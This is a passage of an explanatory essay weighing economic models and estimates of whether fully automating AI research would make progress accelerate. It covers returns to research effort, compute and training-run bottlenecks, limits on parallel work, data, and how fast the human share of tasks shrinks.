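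The step from A to E is exact only when better software reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher. Better software can also make AI researchers cleverer, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that a given gain in training efficiency is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they call "potentially questionable". Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve very little. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that the equation describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also make its AI researchers more intelligent.

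### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computation needed for training. The pace is ten times the original after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

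4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that once took a year would take about five weeks. The table compares their automated laboratory with one that has the same β and first doubling but never adds a researcher.

| Doubling of software quality | Time with a fixed human workforce | Time with a fully automated workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 3.4 months |
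| 3rd | 18 months | 2.6 months |
| 5th | 6 years | 1.5 months |
| 7th | 25 years | 26 days |
| 9th | 101 years | 15 days |

The human column understates real progress, because companies have kept up their pace by adding staff and chips every year. But it shows how much current progress depends on those additions, and why a workforce that adds to itself could matter so much.

Both columns start at today's pace, so the calculation includes no jump on the day of full automation. The equation cannot give a believable figure for that jump. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 4,000 people, research labour would increase 5,000-fold. Progress would immediately become 150,000 times faster with λ at 1.40, or 30 times faster with λ at 0.4, which a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes as around the harshest penalty in use.

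A λ of 1.40 is hard to defend because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They say there is too little data to determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If r stays at 1.39, the same calculation gives 23 months when λ is 1 and 32 months when λ is 0.7. If the estimate of r is right, reaching the tenfold pace would probably take two or three years, before allowing for any initial jump.

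The calculation also goes far beyond anything economists have observed. Nine doublings make software 512 times better, and if labour grows in proportion, 20 million researchers become ten billion. Ho and Whitfill note that economists wrote the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. In their example, it implies that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford would make infinite progress in five minutes, but in fact the copies would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

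Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects AI to reach infinite capability on a particular date. A formula that predicts this can still be a good guide early on, just as exponential growth describes the spread of an epidemic before it starts to run out of people to infect. He also shows that the infinity comes from the choice of formula. In the equation above, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage. If each doubling instead raised it by a fixed amount, progress would still eventually grow faster than any exponential, but it would never reach infinity. Nobody has good enough data to choose between the two formulas.

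### Estimating r from past research

Human research follows the same growth equation, so researchers can estimate r before any laboratory has automated its work. When both growth rates are constant, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language modelling. They measured software quality using estimates of how much less computation later models need to match earlier ones. They had only an average growth rate for each field, which they assumed was constant. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, so its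 lower end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, extend well below it.

Counting papers misses much of the work of companies that publish little, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, which combines staff and computing power at OpenAI since late 2022. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. They add that if computing power stayed fixed while AI labour multiplied, a standard economic formula would cut all their estimates by two thirds, putting every one below 1.

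There are as many good reasons to think the estimates from papers are too low as to think they are too high. Language models use techniques from other fields, such as "residual connections" from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the effort behind those techniques. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research grew more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them, so counting the outside research would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out the improvements companies make to a model after its main training. They also note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability matter more than the equation implies.

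On the other hand, computing power grew very fast over the same years, and some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never have seen its value. The available estimates of r for AI research also measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. This mismatch could push the answer in either direction.

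Forethought collects estimates of r from more fields: 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, it divides a 28% yearly improvement in efficiency by roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers, which gives 4. Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements after training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities, to reach a best guess between 1 and 4. Allowing for fixed hardware lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. Each of these adjustments is a guess, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold. The rough agreement with Ho and Whitfill is weak evidence, because both rely on Epoch AI's methods and data.

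In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) conclude that r for software is around 1, possibly slightly higher, and give a probability of about 50% that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. The estimate leaves out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress. They compare the process with the growth of the human population, whose successive doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, as more people produced more ideas and those ideas helped feed a larger population. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect r to fall below 1 in any technology as it nears its physical limits.

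Even if a rival government knew that r was below 1, it would still have reason to worry, because much of the danger in the first year comes from the initial jump in speed, which r does not determine. Forethought suggests that the first fully automated laboratory might double its software quality in a month or two, compared with about six months when Eth and Davidson wrote. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The value of r therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump.

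### A slow laboratory, a normal one and an automated one

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to estimate that jump by comparing three imaginary companies. All have the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
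| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has hired fast | The level of the world's 100 best |
| Computing power in total | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a speedup of at least roughly 10 times, and the essay's best guess is 20 times.

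AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff and SlowCorp has a fifth of it, but the essay treats these two changes as about equally important, to allow for the inefficiency of large teams. It also responds to the view that today's mix of people and chips is special. Hypothetical aliens who had computers like ours but thought 50 times more slowly could argue in the same way that faster thinking would hardly help them, and our own progress suggests that they would be wrong.

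Commenters found a weak point in SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips for every researcher and no time for a normal training run, since those take longer than a week. One argued that such a company would flounder mostly because AI development has adapted to a different ratio of people to chips. A laboratory that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have automated more of its routine experiments and would lose much less. NormalCorp never had this handicap, so AutomatedCorp gains nothing from its removal. Another commenter thought 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred the figure of ten to 20.

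A formula can show how much smaller the speedup might be than the slowdown. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other, and even unlimited AI labour makes software progress only about 30 times faster. Giving the two inputs equal weight reproduces that limit. With the essay's allowance for team size, SlowCorp has about 1/155 of NormalCorp's effective labour and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. The formula then gives SlowCorp 1/23 of NormalCorp's progress, a more severe slowdown than the essay assumes, but gives AutomatedCorp only seven times NormalCorp's progress.

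So a reader can accept that SlowCorp would be crippled and still reject the tenfold jump. Under this formula, a tenfold speedup takes about 800 times NormalCorp's labour, and a twentyfold speedup takes more than 100,000 times. Economists have no good estimate of how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, and the essay's figures would be achievable if it substitutes more easily than the formula assumes.

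Better judgement would help more than greater numbers. Those calculations assume AutomatedCorp's researchers are no better than NormalCorp's, but in the essay they are world-class. If their skill let AutomatedCorp get three times as much from every unit of computing power, in line with Kokotajlo and Lifland's small survey, the formula would give a speedup of 15. A speedup of ten times or more is therefore plausible if AI researchers choose experiments as well as the best people do, but doubtful if they are only fast and numerous. The figure of 15 is relative to a company of people working without AI, so a laboratory that had already automated most of its research would have less to gain.

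## How to find what limits research once people no longer do

If people are the slowest step in AI research, removing them makes some other step the slowest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three features that determine what AI can do for any field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. A laboratory without people would still have to wait for chips, training runs and, in some fields, physical tests. The longer those waits, the less the laboratory gains from removing its last people.

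Suppose ten of the hours in the 100-hour project are computation that AI cannot speed up. People still do five hours of work, and AI does the remaining 85 hours of work 100 times faster than people would. The project takes 10 + 5 + 0.85 = 15.85 hours, a speedup of 6.3. If AI then takes over the last five hours of human work, the project takes 10.9 hours, a speedup of 9.2. This last step makes research about 1.5 times faster, whereas it made research six times faster when nothing had to wait for computation.

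Let c be the share of the original time that goes to such computation, and h the share that goes to work people still do. However fast the AI is, removing the people can speed up research by a factor of at most 1 + h/c. If h is 5%, that limit is 6 when c is 1%, 1.5 when c is 10%, and 1.1 when c is 50%.

A timesheet from a laboratory today would probably understate c, because researchers write code or plan the next experiment while the last one runs, and so spend little time waiting for the computation. If AI cuts ten hours of planning to six minutes, a ten-hour experiment that used to run alongside the planning accounts for almost all of the delay.

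### Computing power for experiments

Companies already use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Automated researchers would produce ideas much faster than anybody could add chips to test them. They would also run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

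Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and data in five. Two of the researchers thought AI systems would generate ideas easily but have much more trouble telling good ones from bad. If the only way to tell is to run the experiment, adding AI researchers will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to be run.

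Labour might partly replace experiments, because researchers who think harder can design better tests, try ideas on small models first and skip the ones that are likely to fail. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far this goes. They used a growth equation like the one behind the 17-month calculation, but made research effort depend on both labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution σ between the two. They then worked out when software progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips, once AI could replace human researchers:

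- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour is only part of research effort. If computing has two thirds of the weight, r must exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case a fixed human staff could set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

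To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should have bought many more chips per employee. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

In their baseline model, research depends on staff and the raw amount of computing power. A 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, so σ is 2.58 and staff and computing are strong substitutes. In their other model, research depends on staff and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. Chips became cheaper, but those models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies still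 shifted their spending towards computing, which suggests that staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose labour and computing start with equal weight, and a laboratory multiplies its labour by 100 without adding any chips. Its research effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but does not rise at all if σ is zero.

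Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the second model has to estimate how companies trade staff against a quantity that never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its estimate "could be badly wrong". An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was nine times its training computing. This is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu took from the press report for the same company and year, which leaves little reason to trust that the ratio has been stable.

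Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could improve the extrapolation. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. That alone does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, because the gain happens only once. AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating would keep loosening the limit.

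The elasticity of 0.61 in Tadepalli's model measures how well research tasks substitute for one another, so it is not enough to determine what limits research once people no longer do. Tadepalli notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves a full account of its role to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham say they do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

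A company short of chips can also buy more. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the software one, and politics could slow it further. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

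### Long training runs and the delay between rounds

More chips do not necessarily shorten the wait for a new model. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow process in AI research, since the largest can take three months or more. If each generation of AI researchers must train from scratch for three months before it can design the next, a laboratory can complete at most four generations a year, even if all other work takes no time.

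Four generations a year could still bring fast progress if each were a large enough improvement. Software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, or about 2.7 times a year. Ten times that pace would mean about 27 doublings a year, or nearly seven per generation. Each new model's software would have to be about 100 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and the laboratory would have to find all those improvements without help from a newly trained model. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem by assuming that every improvement enlarges the workforce immediately. From the third doubling onwards, each of its doublings takes less than three months, which is shorter than a generation.

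Long training runs also shrink the gain from automating the last of the human work. Suppose a new generation of models used to take a year to develop, including a three-month training run. The run still takes three months and people still do work that takes 5% of a year, but AI now does everything else 100 times faster. The cycle takes 112 days. If AI sped up the human work by the same factor, the cycle would take 94 days, which is about a fifth faster.

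The main reply is that a laboratory can repeatedly improve an existing model through further training, or give it better tools, instead of starting from scratch. Better code for running the AI researchers also lets the laboratory run more of them almost immediately, without retraining. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train the same model in six weeks instead of three months, but it cannot use the whole saving both to finish sooner and to train a better model. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far any of these workarounds can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

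Ord generalises the problem using what he calls the generation time, which is how long a loop takes to get from one improvement to the next. Designing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the way a large model trains takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. The quick loops cover only a small part of AI research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might get somewhat better, but it would be very unlikely to take off if the underlying model never changed.

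Ord uses generation times to test the prediction that AI capability could become infinite on a particular date. That would require infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the one before, because rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on add up to a year. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. The total also grows without limit if rounds have any minimum length, even an hour. In either case, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, however large.

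Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. It would rule out infinite progress but not extremely fast progress. If the shortest round took a week and doubled an AI system's capability, a year would bring 52 doublings, a more than four-quadrillion-fold improvement, unless another limit slowed progress first. If the shortest round took three months and also doubled capability, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast as software progress today.

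Ord finds it plausible that progress will accelerate while automation shortens the generation time from human to machine timescales. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than before, and eventually level off. On this account, full automation would end the acceleration rather than make it continue indefinitely. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speedup would bring many of the same dangers.

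### Work that cannot all happen at once

Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the added inputs can do what the original ones do. Doubling research inputs may not double progress, because discovering the same algorithm twice is worth no more than discovering it once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds an argument on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Extra researchers speed up progress only if a laboratory can split its work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

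The exponent λ in the growth equation accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.4, a harsh penalty, multiplying the number of workers by 50 makes research about 5 times faster (50^0.4). Making the original workers think 50 times faster could speed it up much more, because it adds no new people to duplicate work. Making AI researchers faster is therefore more valuable than adding more of them, at least until they have to wait for their experiments.

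Even then, the equation puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. About 32 million times as many researchers would make it 1,000 times faster. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, no matter how many joined its staff. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

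Researchers have to learn from some results before they choose what to try next, because no laboratory can run every conceivable experiment at once. If a model had ten trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. With present technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

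Trammell identifies two obstacles to doing more research at once. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. More chips allow a laboratory to run more chains side by side, but finishing a chain sooner takes faster chips or other new technology. The researchers also have to coordinate, because a million AI systems are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

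Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the usual growth model. Effective research effort is either the labour available or the amount of labour that current methods can put to use at one time, whichever is smaller. Those methods, which Trammell calls parallelisation technology, include accurate simulators and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Full automation would probably raise the ceiling sharply, because copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. What happens afterwards depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising:

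| How fast the ceiling rises | What follows full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour | The usual model holds, and progress explodes if r is above 1 |
| Faster than the technology itself improves, but slower than labour | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

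Past data are little help in telling which row applies. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to use them, so there are few past cases where the ceiling mattered. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time. At some point the extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work, and researchers could then test how far better coordination software moves that point.

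Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but leaves open whether limits on parallel work would delay it. AI researchers could also speed up progress in ways that do not depend on their number. They could become more intelligent, and they would presumably not leave to found rival companies. They currently think too much alike, but developers might be able to make them vary more in how they think than people do. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

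### Data and slow tests

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, after 2028 the internet will not provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them.

In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way to overcome the shortage. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the model learns from whether it succeeded. As long as the check is quick, reliable and inexpensive to run, companies can use computing power to generate as much practice as the model needs. Much of AI research can be checked this way. Karpathy's agent, for example, had a new result about every four minutes.

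Biology is different because whether a drug works depends on living cells, animals and patients. A million AI biologists could design better experiments and interpret them faster, but they could not make cells grow faster, and the results would often be noisy. If half of a project's time goes to tests that nobody can speed up, automating the last 5% of the work raises the project's overall speedup only from 1.8 times to 2.0 times.

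Results are also easier to check in some parts of AI research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. Judging a new basic design for models takes more. They warn that easy targets may produce only a "growth spurt". For example, if the code that runs on a company's chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Progress also stalls if AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If both use the same amount of computing and AI reduces one's use by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half, and the other process then accounts for nearly all of it.

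A laboratory could therefore accelerate in a narrow range of skills and improve much more slowly in others. Ord similarly suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI better than people at work that no program can score. Uneven progress could give society more time to adapt, but it might not reassure a rival government, because Chan and colleagues name cyber operations, along with mathematics, as fields in which AI could become superhuman long before it is superhuman in general.

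Automated researchers might relieve the data shortage by designing new, automatically scored training exercises. It is unclear how well this would work outside mathematics and programming. For the narrower question of whether AI research can accelerate itself, data looks like a weaker limit than computing power, because a computer can test so many of the relevant skills.

### The gain from full automation under each assumption

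The table compares a laboratory that has automated 95% of its original work with one that has automated everything AI can do. In every row, AI works 100 times faster than people. In the rows with a fixed wait, people still do 5% of the original work before the last step. In the rows with an elasticity, labour and computing power start with equal weight and the stock of chips stays the same.

| What limits research besides people | Speedup before the last step | Speedup after it | Gain | When progress could keep accelerating |
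|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 100 | 6.0 times | If r is above 1 |
| Chips, which labour replaces easily (σ = 2.58) | 7.1 | 35 | 5.0 times | If r is above 1 |
| Chips, which labour replaces moderately well (σ = 1) | 4.1 | 10 | 2.4 times | If r is above 2 |
| Duplicated work (λ = 0.4, all extra labour is extra workers) | 3.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 times | If β is below 0.4 |
| Computation that takes 10% of the original time | 6.3 | 9.2 | 1.5 times | It could not, as the speedup stops at 10 |
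| A training run that takes 25% of the original time | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 times | If each run brings a larger improvement than the last |
| Physical tests that take 50% of the original time | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times | It could not, as the speedup stops at 2 |
| Chips, which labour cannot replace (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | None | If ideas become easier to find |

The sixfold gain at the top is the hardest to believe, because it requires experiments that take no time and use no scarce chips. No gain at all is also hard to believe, because it rests on the weaker of Whitfill and Wu's two models and would mean that a laboratory with far more researchers, thinking far faster, could get nothing more out of the same chips. A real laboratory would probably face several of these limits at once, which would reduce its gain further.

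However, the table assumes that AI chooses experiments no better than people do. This choice may well be among the last tasks that people give up. Kokotajlo and Lifland's small survey suggested that the researchers who choose best get about three times as much from their experiments as the median researcher. If the AI system that takes over is three times as good as the people it replaces, the laboratory needs only a third as many experiments. In the row with 10% computation, the speedup then rises from 6.3 to about 24, a 3.7-fold gain instead of a 1.5-fold one.

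Making AI faster would not have the same effect. If AI worked 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100, the gain in the row with 10% computation would still be 1.5 times.

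## How to tell whether acceleration starts at the last human task or earlier

Progress accelerates when each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next one. A laboratory that becomes six times faster when it automates its last human tasks, and then stays at that speed, is not accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or chips. They distinguish this from automatability, the point at which AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people. A laboratory could reach either self-sustaining acceleration or automatability first.

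In the growth equation, a fully automated laboratory accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. A laboratory that still needs people may also accelerate, depending on how well AI labour can make up for scarce human labour and whether the human part of the work keeps shrinking.

### If people keep a fixed share of the work

The following illustration rests on assumptions, not measurements. AI does a share a of all research tasks and people do the rest, and neither the share nor the number of people changes. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a case that economists call Cobb–Douglas. Total research effort is then

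E = (AI labour)^a × (human labour)^(1−a)

If AI does 80% of the tasks, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Since AI labour grows in proportion to software quality A, the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, is proportional to

A^(aλ − β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if aλ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, this means that acceleration sustains itself when

a > 1/r

If r is 1.39, the value used in the 17-month calculation, acceleration starts once AI does more than 72% of the tasks. The threshold is 83% if r is 1.2 and 53% if r is 1.9, the two ends of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If r is 1 or less, acceleration doesn't start even when AI does all the tasks.

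The table uses the exponents from the 17-month calculation (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). Every laboratory in it starts at today's pace and takes 4.5 months to double its software quality for the first time.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Effect of each doubling of software quality on the pace | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% slower | Never |
| 72% | Almost none | Never |
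| 80% | 8% faster | 55 months |
| 90% | 19% faster | 25 months |
| 95% | 25% faster | 20 months |
| 100% | 31% faster | 17 months |

A λ above 1 is hard to defend, and a lower λ would lengthen all these times, but the 72% threshold depends only on r. In this illustration, progress goes from steady to accelerating as automation rises from 72% to 80%. Full automation differs only in degree from what came just before it, since automating the last 5% of tasks brings the tenfold pace forward by three months.

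In the Cobb–Douglas case, however, people are very easy to replace. Suppose a laboratory where AI does 80% of the tasks cut its staff from 4,000 people to one. According to the formula, eight times as many AI researchers would make up for the loss. Few people who have worked in a laboratory would believe this, because the one remaining person would have to do a fifth of all the tasks.

At the other extreme, every task is indispensable and the elasticity is zero. If humans still do any fixed share of the tasks, even a thousandth, that share eventually caps research effort and progress slows. On this assumption, acceleration can last only if humans do none of the tasks, so fully automated research does differ in kind from AI-assisted research.

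Even then, progress could accelerate for a while before the last human task is automated. While AI labour is still fairly scarce, people can help with tasks that AI can also do, so the two kinds of labour add together. With the same exponents, progress starts to accelerate when AI supplies 72% of all labour and stops accelerating when the human tasks become the limit. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the acceleration lasts for about five doublings of software quality, and the pace rises 2.7-fold before it begins to fall. If AI can do 95%, the pace rises only about 1.5-fold. A rival watching from outside could easily mistake the start of such a rise for an intelligence explosion.

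### If the human share keeps shrinking

Laboratories automate a growing share of their work over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones compared a single wave of automation with automation that continues year after year. They assumed that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If the elasticity were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and investment in machines could produce explosive growth without further automation.

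A single wave of automation raises the output of ideas, but in the long run the economy returns to its old growth rate, because the number of researchers limits it again. Continuous automation, by contrast, keeps raising the number of researchers per remaining task, even if the laboratory hires nobody. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100 tasks, and every year AI automates half of the tasks that people still do. The number of researchers per task doubles every year, from ten at first to 20 after one year and 40 after two. As long as AI labour is plentiful, research effort grows with the number of researchers per task.

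If the human share of tasks halves at regular intervals, growth is faster but its rate stays steady. For progress to accelerate, each halving has to come sooner than the one before. That could happen if the timing depends on how quickly AI improves rather than on a fixed schedule.

The growth equation shows how fast the human share of tasks would have to shrink for progress to accelerate. Suppose every task is indispensable, AI labour is plentiful, and the human share falls in proportion to A^(−μ), where μ measures how quickly better AI takes over the remaining tasks. Research effort is then proportional to A^μ, and progress accelerates if μ is larger than 1/r. With r at 1.39, AI has to take over at least 39% of the remaining human tasks each time software quality doubles. After ten doublings, people would still do some of the original tasks, though less than 1% of them, and progress would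 have been accelerating the whole time.

Aghion and colleagues likewise construct an example in which growth becomes infinite on a particular date without complete automation. So Amdahl's law limits a laboratory that stays at 95% automation, but doesn't necessarily limit one that continues to 99% and then 99.9%. The argument's weakness is that it requires AI to keep automating the remaining tasks fast enough. If AI takes over everything except one indispensable judgement, and needs ten years to learn to make it, Amdahl's law limits the laboratory for those ten years.

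Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to simulate gradual automation. In its model, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute, and AI takes over tasks step by step. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100%, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. Epoch AI wrote the model's code and lets readers change its assumptions in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The forecast covers the whole economy, so the three-year figure doesn't apply to a single laboratory.

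*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model in which progress in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Tasks that hold up the rest do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

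The simulation assumes fully automated software research, so it cannot show whether the last human task in a software laboratory matters. It does suggest that other sectors can contribute to an explosion while people still do almost all the work in those sectors. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought had earlier estimated about a 50% chance that software could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for building more chips. The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depend on factories, where people and physical processes would probably make each round of improvement much slower.

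### How fast the human share has been shrinking

Tadepalli tries to measure whether the human share is shrinking fast enough. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve quickly.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do theirs. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, because only efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce. Without those gains, a laboratory with ten people and AI labour worth 100 researchers can never do more than the work of 110, however many tasks its AI can do.

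Each condition comes down to a ratio that has to exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- Capability returns are the rate at which the human share shrinks, divided by the growth rate of research effort multiplied by (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at frontier laboratories, used as a proxy for research effort, grows about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency ratio is the first growth rate divided by the second, both measured in logarithms, which gives 1.07.

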